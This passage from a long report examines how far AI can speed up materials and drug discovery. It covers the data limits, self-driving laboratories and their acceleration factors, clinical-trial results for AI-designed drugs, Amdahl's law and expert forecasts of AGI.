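The 153 beginners in the trial found videos more helpful than any language model, which supports the idea that text leaves out something important. But MOSAIC learned from written procedures and still helped chemists make more than 35 new compounds, so written instructions may be enough when the reader already has the skills.

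### Could investment remove these obstacles?

An opposing view is that experiments look hard to learn from only because nobody has yet paid for enough of them. Albergotti (*AI teaches a bitter biology lesson*, 2026) argues that biology will advance through automated trial and error and brute-force analysis of very large datasets. He compares this with the "bitter lesson" of computer scientist Richard Sutton, who argued in 2019 that AI's greatest successes came from replacing human expertise with more computing power. Channing and Ghosh also think the main barriers are not technical, but they blame institutions: universities give researchers little credit for building datasets, laboratories use incompatible formats, and few fields have a shared test like CASP.

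The best evidence that investment works comes from simulation. Models trained on older collections of crystals systematically underestimated energies and forces in structures far from equilibrium, because those collections contained few such structures. OMat24 deliberately included distorted structures, and training on it greatly reduced or removed the problem. The best F1 on Matbench Discovery rose from about 0.6 in early results to 0.925, when the five leading models had all trained on OMat24, though better model designs also contributed. Berkeley Lab says that models trained on DFT data can match DFT's quality 10,000 times faster. However, these gains are all in imitating DFT and do not show that laboratories can make more of the proposed materials.

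More accurate simulation would help with that, and Barroso-Luque and colleagues point to a newer collection of 400,000 structures calculated with the more accurate r²SCAN method. Researchers could train a model on the larger collection, calculated with a faster method, and then correct it with the smaller one. This should reduce errors from the DFT approximation, but the model would still not learn which by-product forms first in a furnace.

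There is less evidence for building large new sets of experimental data. The strongest precedent is the Protein Data Bank, since Liang and Zardecki (2025), in *RCSB Protein Data Bank (PDB)*, say that the protein research behind the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry depended critically on open access to it. But it took 55 years to reach its present size. Keeping more of the results that laboratories already produce might be a cheaper place to start. *Structural biology data archiving* reports that keeping a structure in the archive permanently costs about 1% as much as determining it. If the figure is similar for failed syntheses, laboratories are saving very little by discarding those results, compared with what the experiments cost.

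General reasoning ability could also reduce the need for experiments, if skills learned on digital problems carry over. *Openhagen Worlds* (2026) tested part of this idea by training a small language model on simulated laboratory projects. In one type of project, the model gets a claimed effect, a table of data, a log of quality problems and a budget for more experiments, and has to decide whether the claim holds up. Success on new projects of this type rose from 58% after 8 rounds of training to 72% after 16. On projects that compared methods, success fell from 11 of 64 attempts to 8 of 64. The fall could easily be chance, but there is no sign that the improvement carried over. Both kinds of project were simulated, so the result is even weaker evidence about work with real materials.

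Bisht and colleagues doubt that larger models will be enough. They cite a study of more than 25,000 runs by scientific agents, in which the agents ignored evidence in 68% of runs and revised their beliefs after a contrary result in only 26% of cases. The underlying model accounted for 41.4% of the explained variance in success, compared with 1.5% for the software around it. Bisht and colleagues take this to suggest that better software around a model will not fix the problem. The same result would be expected if better models could fix it, so the study does not settle whether general progress in AI will carry over to experiments.

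Using several current models is a poor substitute for using better ones. When Bisht and colleagues asked for new hypotheses in materials science, ten answers from ten models contained the equivalent of only 3.6 distinct ideas, compared with 2.9 for ten answers from one model. If models keep proposing similar experiments, spending more on laboratories will yield less new information than it could.

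### Ranking the causes

What past records contained best explains why AI has progressed faster on some tasks than on others. Large collections of relevant answers existed for protein structures and synthesis plans, but not for yields, RNA structures or recipes for new materials. The weakness of this explanation is that once AI has failed at a task, it is easy to decide that the data were uninformative. Projects such as OpenBind, which is collecting structures of proteins with ligands, offer a fairer test because people can predict how much AI will improve before the data arrive.

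The speed and cost of checking come second. They explain why binder design improved faster than film recipes, but not why AI succeeded so early with protein structures. The two explanations are closely related, because cheap experiments can produce the missing records. DFT fits both explanations, since researchers could use it to generate more than a hundred million answers, and models quickly learned to imitate them.

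Unrecorded details of procedure rank third. They help explain the difference between inorganic synthesis and protein production, but do little to explain the poor predictions of RNA structures. Simulation errors rank fourth because they occurred in fields where progress was fast as well as in those where it was slow, and they do the most harm where experiments to detect them are too expensive. Manual skill ranks last for now. Determining protein structures takes a lot of skill, but human scientists had done that work before AlphaFold 2 began training, and the film recipes failed before anyone had to carry them out.

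## Can automated laboratories remove the limit?

Of the obstacles, investment could most directly reduce the slowness and cost of experiments, and companies and universities are trying to do this by automating them. Machines that repeat a fixed procedure are already common. *Self-Driving Scanning Probe Microscopy* distinguishes automated experiments, in which researchers define every step in advance, from autonomous ones, which change course as results come in. A self-driving laboratory is autonomous. A model predicts the outcome of each experiment the laboratory could run and estimates how uncertain each prediction is. A rule uses these predictions to pick an experiment, machines run it and measure the result, and the model updates its predictions for the next round.

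### Choosing the next experiment

The usual method for predicting results and picking the next experiment is Bayesian optimisation. Suppose a chemist wants to know which temperature between 60 and 140 °C, in steps of 10 °C, gives the highest yield, and has already measured yields of 30% at 60 °C and 50% at 140 °C.

Before it has any data, the model assumes a yield of 40% at every temperature, give or take 20 points. It also assumes that temperatures close together give similar yields. The correlation ρ between the yields at two temperatures d degrees apart is e^(−d²/800), which is 0.88 for 10 °C and 0.14 for 40 °C. After a single measurement y, the model's estimates for another temperature are

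prediction = 40 + ρ(y − 40)

uncertainty = 20 × √(1 − ρ²).

At 130 °C, next to the measured 50%, the prediction is about 49%, give or take 9 points. At 100 °C, far from both measurements, the prediction is still 40% and the uncertainty is still almost 20 points. (With several measurements, the model combines them and allows for the correlations between them.)

A good rule has to select promising temperatures without ignoring those where the model's predictions are uncertain. One simple rule adds twice the uncertainty to the prediction for each untested temperature, then picks the temperature with the highest total.

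| Temperature | Score in round 1 | Score in round 2 | Score in round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70 °C | 50 | 52 | 50 |
| 80 °C | 66 | 72 | 62 |
| 90 °C | 75 | 84 (picked) | – |
| 100 °C | 79 | 83 | 76 (picked) |
| 110 °C | 81 (picked) | – | – |
| 120 °C | 78 | 80 | 74 |
| 130 °C | 68 | 72 | 68 |

The rule starts with 110 °C, mostly because nobody has tested anything near it, and the yield is 70%. The model then predicts 67% at 120 °C and only 55% at 90 °C. But its uncertainty is 14 points at 90 °C, compared with 7 at 120 °C, so the rule picks 90 °C, which gives 64%. Because the yields at 90 °C and 110 °C are both good, the model predicts 71% at 100 °C, and the experiment gives 73%. Every remaining score then falls below 73, so the chemist can stop.

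The search took five experiments, including the first two. Testing the nine temperatures in random order would also take five on average to reach the best one, although the chemist would have to test the rest to be sure. Bayesian optimisation therefore saves little with only one variable. Four variables with nine settings each would give 6,561 combinations, and there a model that can learn from neighbouring results can save many more experiments.

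### How many experiments the loop saves

The acceleration factor is the number of experiments a baseline method needs to reach a given result, divided by the number the loop needs. *A self-driving laboratory advances the Pareto front for material properties* gives the example of a random search that takes 40 experiments to match what a loop achieves in 20, which is a factor of 2.

Random search is a useful baseline because its progress is easy to calculate. A laboratory needs about 69 random experiments to have an even chance of finding a recipe in the top 1%, since 0.99⁶⁹ ≈ ½. A loop with an acceleration factor of 6 would need about 12.

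*Benchmarking Self-Driving Labs* (Adesiji, Wang and colleagues, 2025) collected 33 published acceleration factors, which ranged from 1.3 to 100 with a median of 6. The factors tended to be higher in searches with more variables, and the median differed greatly depending on the baseline used for comparison.

| Baseline | Published factors | Median | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random search | 19 | 5 | 2–100 |
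| Evenly spread experiments, fixed in advance | 6 | 35 | 2.5–61 |
| Another algorithm | 6 | 6.5 | 1.4–20 |
| People | 2 | 1.3 | 1.3 |

These groups cover different materials and numbers of variables, so the baseline may not explain the whole difference. Still, a factor of 35 over a fixed grid does not mean that a laboratory works 35 times as fast as a chemist. Only two of the 33 figures involve people. In one, Bayesian optimisation beat experts by a factor of 1.3 at tuning a single temperature. The other compares people with random search.

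A more informative contest pitted an optimiser against 50 expert chemists, with both trying to improve the yield of the same reaction using existing experimental data. According to Adesiji and colleagues, the chemists' yields were 15% higher over the first five experiments, presumably because they could use their knowledge of chemistry, which the optimiser lacked. By the fifteenth experiment the optimiser was ahead on average, and within 50 experiments it had found the best conditions, which none of the chemists found.

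The factor also depends on how good a result the laboratory wants. *Autonomous optimization of non-aqueous Li-ion battery electrolytes via robotic experimentation* reports a factor of 10 for finding the highest conductivity and 6 for getting within about 2% of it. For targets below 95% of the highest conductivity, the optimiser's advantage was negligible because many mixtures conducted almost as well as the best one.

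Most of the evidence is also indirect. Only seven of the 33 factors come from running both searches in a laboratory, and the rest come from replaying old data or from simulations. Papers also define the term differently. *Agents for sequential learning using multiple-fidelity data* subtracts the two numbers of experiments instead of dividing them, so 40 against 20 would give 20 rather than 2. Volk and Abolhasani (2024), in *Performance metrics to unleash the power of self-driving labs*, warn that optimisation speed is a poor guide to a laboratory's capability when studies have different problems to solve. A median of 6 is therefore reasonable evidence that loops beat random search, but weak evidence of how much they would speed up a competent research group.

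### Droplets, printed metal and a start-up

PoLARIS, a laboratory at North Carolina State University, was given a task that suits automation: making flat, lead-free crystals, billionths of a metre thick, that emit light. Researchers chose the ingredients and told the system to maximise brightness, and the software varied the amounts, temperature and reaction time. Each recipe became a tiny droplet flowing through a tube, and instruments automatically measured the light from the product. The system ran 120 experiments in 12 hours, according to NC State's *AI-Powered Lab Discovers Brighter Lead-Free Nanomaterials in 12 Hours*.

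The work appeared in Nature Communications in May 2026. Its abstract describes crystals of up to six elements and a way to use changes in the flow to work out how the ingredients react, which could help chemists more than a single good recipe would. NC State calls the resulting material best in class and says the laboratory navigated billions of potential recipes. The laboratory made 120 of them. The university's announcement includes no comparison with random search or with chemists, so there is no acceleration factor to compare with the others.

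A University of Toronto team searched for nickel-cobalt-chromium alloys that could withstand the heat inside a jet engine. The team printed several compositions on one base plate, using a laser to melt metal powder as a nozzle fed it in. Talbot and Zou (2025), in *Design of New NiCoCr Alloys for Additive Manufacturing through High-Throughput Experiments*, say this avoids the delay of making and testing alloys one at a time. Alloys also suit this kind of search because each metal does not need its own site in the crystal, so the mixing that spoiled Di Gianluca and colleagues' Hf₂MoIr would not count as a failure here.

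The model started with data on 27 alloys and chose new ones over six rounds. Gaulin reports in *AI-Driven Lab Discovers 3D-Printable Alloys for Extreme Heat* that the team also tried 90 combinations of laser power, scanning speed and powder feed to find settings that gave dense, stable metal. When one alloy cracked, the team gave that result to the model, which moved the search towards compositions that were easier to print. According to U of T Engineering, the laboratory found six promising alloys within a few weeks.

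All six alloys were about 40% harder at room temperature than an alloy with equal parts of the three metals. At 600 °C, the hardest was only 4.4% harder than Inconel 625, an established nickel alloy, and repeat tests are needed to confirm that difference. Another gained 84.6% less mass than Inconel 625 from oxidation at 1,000 °C, but half of this alloy is chromium, which is well known for forming a protective oxide. The team has not tested how far the alloys stretch before breaking or how well they withstand repeated stress, and a jet engine needs both properties.

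Companies claim higher speeds. Radical AI, founded in New York in 2024, says its laboratory can make and characterise more than 25 alloys in a day (Rock-Torcivia, 2026, *How Radical AI is building a self-driving materials lab*). The company raised $55 million in July 2025 and reportedly another $60 million later. Its chief science officer, Gerbrand Ceder, previously helped lead the A-Lab's research. *Multi-principal element alloy discovery using directed energy deposition and machine learning* (2023) had already reported printing 25 alloys in four hours. If Radical AI's claim is right, the progress is in measuring alloys as fast as they are made, and the range of those measurements matters more than the number of samples.

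### Improving a recipe and finding a material

PoLARIS improved a recipe for a kind of material that chemists already knew how to make. The Toronto team went further by identifying six alloys that nobody had singled out before, but it searched a continuous range of mixtures of three familiar metals. In both cases almost every experiment gave a useful measurement, because even a dim crystal or a soft alloy indicates what to try next.

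Searching for a new compound is often different, because if ten recipes all give the wrong crystal, they all score zero and the optimiser can't tell from the scores what to try next. The A-Lab partly avoided this by identifying the by-products and using them to choose another recipe, which requires chemical knowledge as well as statistics. In simulations of a two-variable search, Adesiji and colleagues made the peak narrower and steeper, and the number of experiments the optimiser needed rose in proportion to the steepness. Measurement noise raised the number drastically for the steepest peaks.

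The optimiser also searches only the variables that people give it. If the best product needs a solvent that is not on the list, or an extra hour of grinding, the optimiser will not find it, however many rounds it runs. For example, tuning the temperature would probably not have fixed Material Discovery Bench's film recipes. Self-driving laboratories are therefore most useful for speeding up the work after somebody has found a recipe that partly works.

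### What people still do

Liquids are much easier to automate than solids because a pump can measure them and move them to the next machine. Powders clump and stick, and something has to load the furnace, wait for it to cool and retrieve the sample. The A-Lab's robots did this for some powders in 2023, but other labs are still researching how to join the stages. *Nottingham develops self-driving laboratory for advanced materials discovery* (Attwood, November 2026) describes a system in which two robotic arms prepare a solution, take it to a furnace and collect the product after cooling. Tanvir Hussain, the professor behind the system, said reliability across the different stages was a key challenge.

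Testing is also unevenly automated. Radical AI's microscope, X-ray and oxidation measurements run without people, but pulling samples until they break is only partly automated, and scientists still help the software interpret images. Some unusual measurements are starting to be automated. Poltorak (2026), in *This AI scientist can run an X-ray experiment*, describes an AI agent from Northeastern University that sets up X-ray experiments, runs them and changes its approach partway through.

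People also refill the machines, clear blocked tubes and replace worn parts. A laboratory that runs overnight needs equipment that rarely fails, since one jam can waste the remaining hours. Unfamiliar faults are the hardest to handle because nobody has written a procedure for them.

Researchers also still choose the problem. Asharq Al-Awsat, a pan-Arab newspaper, points out that picking the next experiment within a fixed goal is different from picking what to study. Choosing the problem takes little time compared with the experiments, but a poor choice can waste all of them. Hardness was a reasonable first test for the Toronto alloys because it is quick to measure, but testing it first could have led the search to favour brittle alloys. Only later tests will show whether it did.

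### Cloud laboratories and cheaper robots

Milad Abolhasani, who led the PoLARIS project, is one of the strongest advocates of self-driving laboratories. In *Accelerating the Materials Genome Initiative with Self-Driving Labs* (2025), he notes that the American government set a goal in 2011 of bringing new materials into use twice as fast and at half the cost. He argues that computing and shared databases have helped, but that experiments are still a bottleneck, which self-driving laboratories could remove. According to Asharq Al-Awsat's summary of his essay "The Lab That Learns", published in Science in August 2026, he wants to connect instruments, robots, software and data so that laboratories can use one another's results and repeat fewer experiments.

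The equipment is also becoming cheaper and more flexible. Scientific American's *The lab never sleeps. Can the science keep up?* cites falling robot costs, better data handling and the ability to control equipment in ordinary language. Ginkgo, whose laboratory tested GPT-5's mixtures, sells a modular system that can operate more than 100 instruments. Its chief executive, Jason Kelly, says his laboratory is at about the stage Waymo's self-driving cars had reached five years ago.

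A cloud laboratory would let many groups share such equipment by sending it experiments over the internet. Li, Li and colleagues (2020), in *Autonomous discovery of optically active chiral inorganic perovskite nanocrystals*, built one in Shenzhen that let remote users design experiments. Sharing matters because an idle robot costs nearly as much as a busy one. For example, a laboratory that cost $5 million and lasted five years would cost about $2,700 a day before wages and ingredients. That is $110 per alloy if it makes 25 a day, but $2,700 if it makes only one.

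The best argument for these laboratories may be the records they could produce. Unlike most researchers, a machine can log every attempt and every setting with little extra work. At PoLARIS's pace of 120 experiments in 12 hours, a laboratory running day and night would produce 250,000 records, as many as the Protein Data Bank has, in less than three years. However, records of one family of crystals might help little with other materials, so the data would have to come from many laboratories studying different ones.

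Those data are hard to combine because a result may depend on the equipment. A droplet in a narrow tube heats up much faster than a litre of liquid in a flask, so the best temperature for one may be wrong for the other. *AP-Lab*, which describes an automated pilot plant, notes that small deviations in the amount or concentration of an ingredient can markedly change the surface of the product. *Toward self-driving laboratory 2.0 for chemistry and materials discovery* (Lee, Yoo and colleagues, 2026) attributes the limited impact of early self-driving laboratories partly to poor interoperability, narrow scope and reliance on rules written by people.

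Reaction time sets a different kind of limit, because an acceleration factor compares numbers of experiments, not days. For example, finding a recipe in the top 1% takes about 69 random experiments, or 12 chosen by a loop. If each experiment takes a week in a furnace, the loop takes twelve weeks, because it needs each result before choosing the next experiment. A laboratory with 69 furnaces could run all the random experiments in one week, though the loop would still save a great deal of money and material. The loop could also run in batches of four and finish in about three weeks, but it would then choose each experiment without the results of the other three in its batch. These delays matter little when a reaction takes minutes, as in PoLARIS.

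Speeding up one step can also just move the delay to another. *Autonomous Nanomedicine* describes a device that can make 1,000 to 1,200 different drug-carrying nanoparticle mixtures an hour. Its developers validated it on 96 mixtures, and the main problem the review identifies is the gap between making such particles and testing them in living things.

Large gains on single steps can therefore produce only modest gains overall. *What are the limits to biomedical research acceleration through general-purpose AI?* found that most reported speed-ups for physical research tasks were either below a factor of 3 or above a factor of 10. Based on the lower group, it assumes a factor of 2 for research as a whole with current technology. Biomedical work includes slow steps that a search for alloys does not, but a factor of 2 still seems a more realistic starting point for most laboratories than the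 factors of 10 or more reported for well-chosen tasks.

If shared data work as Abolhasani hopes, the average should rise. Researchers could test this by giving one self-driving laboratory the full records of another and counting how many experiments this saves on a related material. Chemists working on the same problem with the same equipment would be a better baseline than random search, since these laboratories are supposed to speed up chemists' work.

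## How much can AI shorten the path from a discovery to a usable product?

A faster laboratory produces candidates sooner, but a drug must still pass trials in patients, and a material must survive manufacture and years of use. These later stages take most of the time, and AI has so far done little to shorten them.

### A drug's twelve years

Drug development usually starts with a target, a protein that researchers think drives a disease. Chemists look for a molecule that acts on the target, improve it, and choose one version as the candidate. After tests in cells and animals, the candidate goes through three phases of human trials. A regulator such as the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) then decides whether to approve it.

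Vas Narasimhan, chief executive of the Swiss drugmaker Novartis, says the whole process takes 12 years on average, including about four before the first human trial, according to Flash.gr's *Η Novartis καταρρίπτει την αισιοδοξία της Anthropic*. The trial figures below come from the FDA, as cited in AIAIAI.FYI's *AI drug pipeline tracker* (2026).

| Stage | Typical time | Share that move on | What takes the time |
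|---|---|---|---|
| Target, molecule, cell and animal tests | About 4 years | – | Computing and laboratory work |
| Phase 1: safety and dose, 20–100 people | Several months | About 70% | Watching for side effects |
| Phase 2: first signs of benefit, up to several hundred patients | Several months to 2 years | About 33% | Finding patients, waiting |
| Phase 3: proof of benefit, 300–3,000 patients | 1–4 years | 25–30% | Finding patients, waiting |
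| Approval | About 6 months for one recent priority review | – | Waiting for the regulator |

Together, the pass rates mean that six or seven of every 100 drugs that enter Phase 1 get through Phase 3. Narasimhan puts the industry figure at 8%. For cancer drugs, *Big Data and Artificial Intelligence in Cancer Drug Discovery* cites an estimate of under 5%, with an average of 10.8 years for the three phases. That is much longer than the total of the FDA's times, presumably because companies also spend years planning trials and recruiting patients.

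Computing matters mainly in the first row, where it can replace some laboratory work. In the World Economic Forum's *Here’s how AI is reshaping drug discovery* (2026), Novartis describes a search for a drug that had to reach the brain. Its software designed 15 million compounds and predicted their properties, and chemists made about 60 instead of thousands. The search produced a promising type of molecule that still needed improvement. Fiona Marshall, the company's head of research, says its average time from starting a project to choosing a candidate has fallen from three years to between 18 and 24 months, according to tradingcenter.it's *Novartis indica ricerca più rapida con l’IA* (2026). Some AI companies claim larger savings, but IntuitionLabs' *AI-Discovered Drugs in Clinical Trials 2026* (2026) found no independent study across companies that confirmed a particular figure.

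### Amdahl's law

Computer scientists use Amdahl's law to work out how much a whole program gains when only part of it runs faster. It applies to any process whose steps follow one another:

speed-up = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s),

where p is the share of the original time that gets faster and s is how many times faster it gets. If AI made 40% of a process 100 times faster, the whole process would speed up by 1 / (0.6 + 0.004), or about 1.7. Making that 40% instantaneous would barely change the answer, because the other 60% would take as long as before.

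Developing a drug takes 12 years, four of them before human trials. Halving those four years cuts the total to ten, a 1.2-fold speed-up. Making that stage 100 times faster cuts the total to about eight, a speed-up of about 1.5-fold. Any larger gain has to come from the trials or the approval process.

The formula covers a single candidate and leaves out its chance of success. At a success rate of 8%, a company has to put an average of 12.5 drugs into trials for each approval, compared with 8.3 at a rate of 12%. The higher rate would produce 50% more approved drugs from the same number of trials, even if each drug took just as long. Better candidates could therefore matter as much as faster development, which is why the results of AI-designed drugs in patients are so important.

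### What the trials have found

Most discussions of these results go back to a 2024 study by Jayatunga and colleagues at Boston Consulting Group. They searched the projects of more than 100 AI-focused biotechnology companies and found 75 drugs that had entered clinical trials since 2015. Few had finished a trial phase by the end of 2023, and *The Omics‐Driven Machine Learning Path to Cost‐Effective Precision Medicine* gives the numbers.

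| Phase | Successes | Rate | 95% confidence interval | Rates cited for the industry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 21 of 24 | 87.5% | 69–96% | 40–65%, about 70% |
| 2 | 4 of 10 | 40% | 17–69% | 29%, 33%, about 40% |

Sources compare AI-discovered drugs with different industry success rates, and the choice of rate greatly affects how much AI appears to help. The Boston Consulting Group team combined its results with historical Phase 3 rates and concluded that AI could double the productivity of drug research, according to *Clinical Potential of AI in Drug Discovery and Development*. But if the normal Phase 1 rate is 70%, as the FDA suggests, a rate of 87.5% increases the number of drugs that pass by only a quarter. For Phase 2, BioSpace's *AI-Enabled Clinical Improvements Confirm Biotech Hype as Success Rates Rise* cites an analysis by PitchBook, a financial data company, that counts 40% as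 an improvement on an industry average of 29%. With only ten drugs, the data cannot distinguish a large improvement from no change or a decline.

Improving the Phase 1 success rate also helps less than improving later ones. At the FDA's rates, 100 drugs entering Phase 1 lead to 70 Phase 2 trials and about 23 Phase 3 trials. Raising the Phase 1 rate to 87.5% would give about 29 Phase 3 trials but require 17 or 18 more Phase 2 trials. Raising the Phase 2 rate from 33% to 41% would give about as many Phase 3 trials without the extra Phase 2 trials.

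The pattern may reflect what each phase tests. *Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology* explains that Phase 1 mostly tests whether the molecule is safe and how the body absorbs and removes it. Phase 2 tests whether acting on the target helps patients. On this reading, AI is good at designing molecules that are safe and that the body handles well, but it has not improved the choice of targets. Bender and colleagues, cited in *Big Data and Artificial Intelligence in Cancer Drug Discovery*, offer an explanation for the Phase 1 results that gives AI less credit: most AI projects use familiar biology and chemistry, which are less likely to cause safety problems whoever designs the molecule.

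There are also doubts about the data. Companies call drugs "AI-discovered" whether AI supplied only a starting point or designed the drug throughout, and many of the results come from the companies themselves, as *A Risk-Tiered Validation Framework for Artificial Intelligence in Drug Discovery* points out. A newer survey, which IntuitionLabs cites, counted 117 "AI-enabled" drugs in human trials by December 2025. Sixty had completed Phase 1, and only eight had completed Phase 2. A drug can complete a trial and fail it, so these counts do not update the success rates.

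### The leading candidates

No drug discovered or designed by AI had full FDA approval as of October 2026, according to IntuitionLabs' *AI Drug Discovery FDA Approvals* (2026). The closest to approval is zasocitinib, a psoriasis pill that the drugmaker Takeda bought from Nimbus for $4 billion. The FDA should decide on it in mid-March 2027.

In two Phase 3 trials, 33% and 25% of patients taking zasocitinib had completely clear skin after 16 weeks, compared with about 1% on placebo (Fierce Biotech, *Takeda clears path to FDA with phase 3 data*, 2026). In a direct comparison with Sotyktu, an approved pill that acts on the same target, zasocitinib cleared the skin of 35% of patients, compared with 14% for Sotyktu (pharmaphorum, *FDA to decide on Takeda's psoriasis blockbuster hope in Q1*, 2026).

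Whether zasocitinib counts as an AI drug is debatable. Nimbus combined machine learning with software from Schrödinger, an American company, that simulates the physics of how molecules interact. Ramy Farid, Schrödinger's chief executive, says people did not hear about the work because "we weren't calling it AI". AI also did not discover the drug's target, an immune enzyme called TYK2. Sotyktu, which acts on the same enzyme, went on the market in 2022. Zasocitinib is therefore good evidence that computation can improve a molecule, but not that AI can find new ways to treat a disease.

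Rentosertib, a drug for the lung-scarring disease idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, is further from approval but a better test of AI. Insilico Medicine, a Hong Kong-listed company, says its AI found both the molecule and its target, an enzyme called TNIK. In a Phase 2a trial of 71 patients in China, the group on the highest dose could breathe out an average of 98 millilitres more after 12 weeks, while the placebo group lost 20. The 95% confidence interval for the high-dose gain is wide, from 11 to 186 millilitres, because the patients were split between four groups. In the high-dose group, 67% finished the treatment, compared with 88% on placebo, and seven patients across the trial stopped because of liver problems.

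In July 2026 Insilico registered a Phase 3 trial with about 320 patients and 52 weeks of treatment. AI cannot shorten those 52 weeks, because the trial tests what the drug does over a year. Another candidate, an asthma antibody from Generate:Biomedicines, entered Phase 3 in December 2025 and will need about 1,600 patients.

Several earlier candidates have failed. DSP-1181, which IntuitionLabs describes as the first AI-designed drug in human trials, took less than 12 months of exploratory research instead of the usual period of about four and a half years, but its developer dropped it after Phase 1. Schrödinger stopped developing a cancer drug in 2025 after two patients died from the treatment.

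### Wrong keys or wrong locks?

Better molecules may not lead to many more drug approvals, according to Hindustan Times' *Biology Is Outsmarting Investors Betting Billions on AI Drugs*, a column that first ran in the Wall Street Journal. The column cites Daphne Koller, who founded the AI drug company Insitro and compares a drug to a key and its target to a lock. AI is getting better at making keys, but most drugs that fail in trials already fit their locks. They fail because acting on the target does not stop the disease. AI could also concentrate effort on targets that researchers already know. The investor Bruce Booth counts more than 100 projects against each of the eight most popular targets and expects AI to increase the crowding.

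Zasocitinib and Sotyktu both act on TYK2, but zasocitinib clears the skin of more than twice as many patients, so the choice of molecule can still matter a great deal when the target is the same. But improving on an existing treatment usually helps patients less than finding the first treatment for a disease, and for many diseases nobody knows a good target.

Supporters of AI reply that it can choose targets too. In *How Successful Are AI-Discovered Drugs in Clinical Trials?*, Jayanth writes that companies and universities are investing heavily in this. Albergotti thinks choosing targets may not require much biological understanding, because software can search for patterns in measurements such as the levels of thousands of proteins in human blood.

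So far the results are mixed. BenevolentAI's software proposed the target for an eczema cream. In a trial of 91 adults, the cream proved safe but did not meet its goals for itching or inflammation. Verge Genomics used AI to find a drug for ALS, a fatal nerve disease. The drug failed in an early trial, where a blood marker that should have fallen rose. Rentosertib is the most encouraging case. Three drugs are too few to show whether AI picks targets better or worse than people do. More evidence will come slowly, because a target is only really tested when patients take a drug that acts on it, whereas a binding sensor can test hundreds of proteins in a few weeks.

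### Eight years or the end of disease

Narasimhan expects AI to cut average drug development time from 12 years to about eight within a decade. He also hopes the share of drugs entering human trials that win approval will rise from 8% to 12%. He says AI could save up to two of the four years before human trials. The other two years would have to come from shortening trials and approval from eight years to six.

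Technology leaders expect far more. Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, said in 2025 that AI might solve all diseases within a decade, and Amodei speaks of compressing a century of medical progress into ten years. Even if development took only eight years, a drug would have to enter development by 2027 to reach patients by 2035. For many diseases, researchers would first have to find a target.

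Both sides have interests in the matter. Narasimhan's company runs trials, though he also sits on Anthropic's board, while Hassabis and Amodei sell AI. Narasimhan thinks the truth is probably "somewhere in the middle" between the technology companies' predictions and the drug industry's scepticism. The two sides disagree largely about how soon AI can predict what a drug will do in the human body. Narasimhan thinks scientists understand only about 5% of the body. If regulators came to trust such predictions, he says, they could require fewer trials and development would become much faster. This would increase p in Amdahl's law. But researchers would have to check the predictions against many completed trials before regulators could rely on them.

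Hassabis also runs Isomorphic Labs, which Alphabet created in 2021 to develop drugs by building on AlphaFold. In November 2026 it raised $5 billion at a reported valuation of $50 billion, more than that of several established drugmakers. It has not yet tested a drug in people. Hassabis first expected trials by the end of 2025 and then by the end of 2026, but with weeks left in 2026 the company said only that it was "gearing up for clinical trials". A delay of a year or so is not unusual in drug development and is little evidence of the molecules' quality, but it does show that predicting a protein's structure removes only one of the obstacles before the first trial.

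### From a new material to a factory

A new material typically takes 10 to 20 years to reach the market, and Rock-Torcivia writes that processing and manufacturing account for most of that time. Materials have no standard series of trials, so there are no pass rates to compare with the FDA's. Radical AI's chief executive, Joseph Krause, calls processing and manufacturing the field's biggest bottleneck. His company had not started on manufacturing by January 2026, but he hopes that with automation it will eventually take a couple of weeks to go from discovering a material to testing whether it can be manufactured.

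The battery compound Na₂LiYCl₆ shows how the work changes between discovery and product. The screening took days and each sample spent hours in the furnace, but a commercial electrolyte would also have to survive repeated charging in a complete battery. At four hours per cycle, a test of 1,000 cycles takes 167 days, even if many batteries are tested at once. Engineers would then have to produce the electrolyte in bulk, form it into thin layers and keep its quality consistent, and a problem at any of these steps could require more laboratory work.

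Suppose that finding a material and testing it in the laboratory takes three of the 15 years needed to turn it into a product. If AI eliminated those three years, the whole process would be 1.25 times as fast. As with drugs, better candidates could shorten the process further, particularly if the search rejected materials that would be hard to manufacture. Most searches cannot do that yet, because their models are trained on data about perfect crystals, which doesn't cover manufacturing.

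In May 2025 the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) said it had no confidence in the data or findings of a paper on AI and materials discovery in industry, and asked for it to be withdrawn. The paper, which an MIT doctoral student posted in November 2024, was the source of a widely quoted claim that scientists at a large American company had discovered 44% more materials with the help of AI. It also claimed that patents and new products had increased.

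The figure was still circulating in January 2026, when Rock-Torcivia reported that researchers using AI were making 44% more material discoveries. Rock-Torcivia credited this to a company called Cypris and did not mention MIT or the withdrawal. Cypris may have had another source, but the number and the claim match the MIT paper's. In the same passage, Rock-Torcivia reported that AI could in some cases cut the 10 to 20 years to one or two. To do that, AI would have to speed up manufacturing nearly as much as discovery.

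## What do these limits imply for forecasts of transformative AI?

Slow trials and factories would delay some versions of transformative AI much more than others. Forecasters use that term, and the related term artificial general intelligence (AGI), for outcomes as different as an AI that can do any office job and an economy that doubles every year. Someone who expects the first by 2035 may therefore agree with someone who expects the second after 2060.

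### What counts as transformative

The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) regularly surveys AI scientists, economists, policy researchers, people in industry and superforecasters, who have unusually good records in forecasting tournaments. Its spring 2026 survey asked when most of the panel would agree that AGI exists. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) defines AGI as an AI on the market that outperforms the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. It must do this on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in each job, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert gave an 80% chance that this happens before 2100. If it does, the median date was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039. Superforecasters' median was 2047.

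An AI could meet this definition of AGI without making a new material or waiting for results from patients. But planning experiments counts as non-physical work, so a model that writes unworkable film recipes might still fall short in some jobs.

In *Machines of Loving Grace*, Dario Amodei describes "powerful AI" as smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields and able to work alone for days or weeks. It runs as millions of copies, at 10 to 100 times human speed. It has no body, but it can direct people and operate laboratory equipment through a computer. He repeats the definition in a later essay, *The Adolescence of Technology*. He counts the years in his medical forecasts from the point when such an AI exists, so the forecasts combine a guess about when AI becomes powerful with a guess about how fast biology can advance after that.

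LEAP also asked experts about AI's effects on society, using a scale devised by the statistician Nate Silver. They gave a 35% chance that by 2040 AI will rank as a technology of the century, like electricity, a 24% chance that it will rank with agriculture, and an 11% chance that it will rank with the rise of humans. Together, that is a 70% chance that AI will be at least as important as electricity by 2040, ten years before their median date for AGI. The panel evidently expects AI to matter a great deal before it can do every office job.

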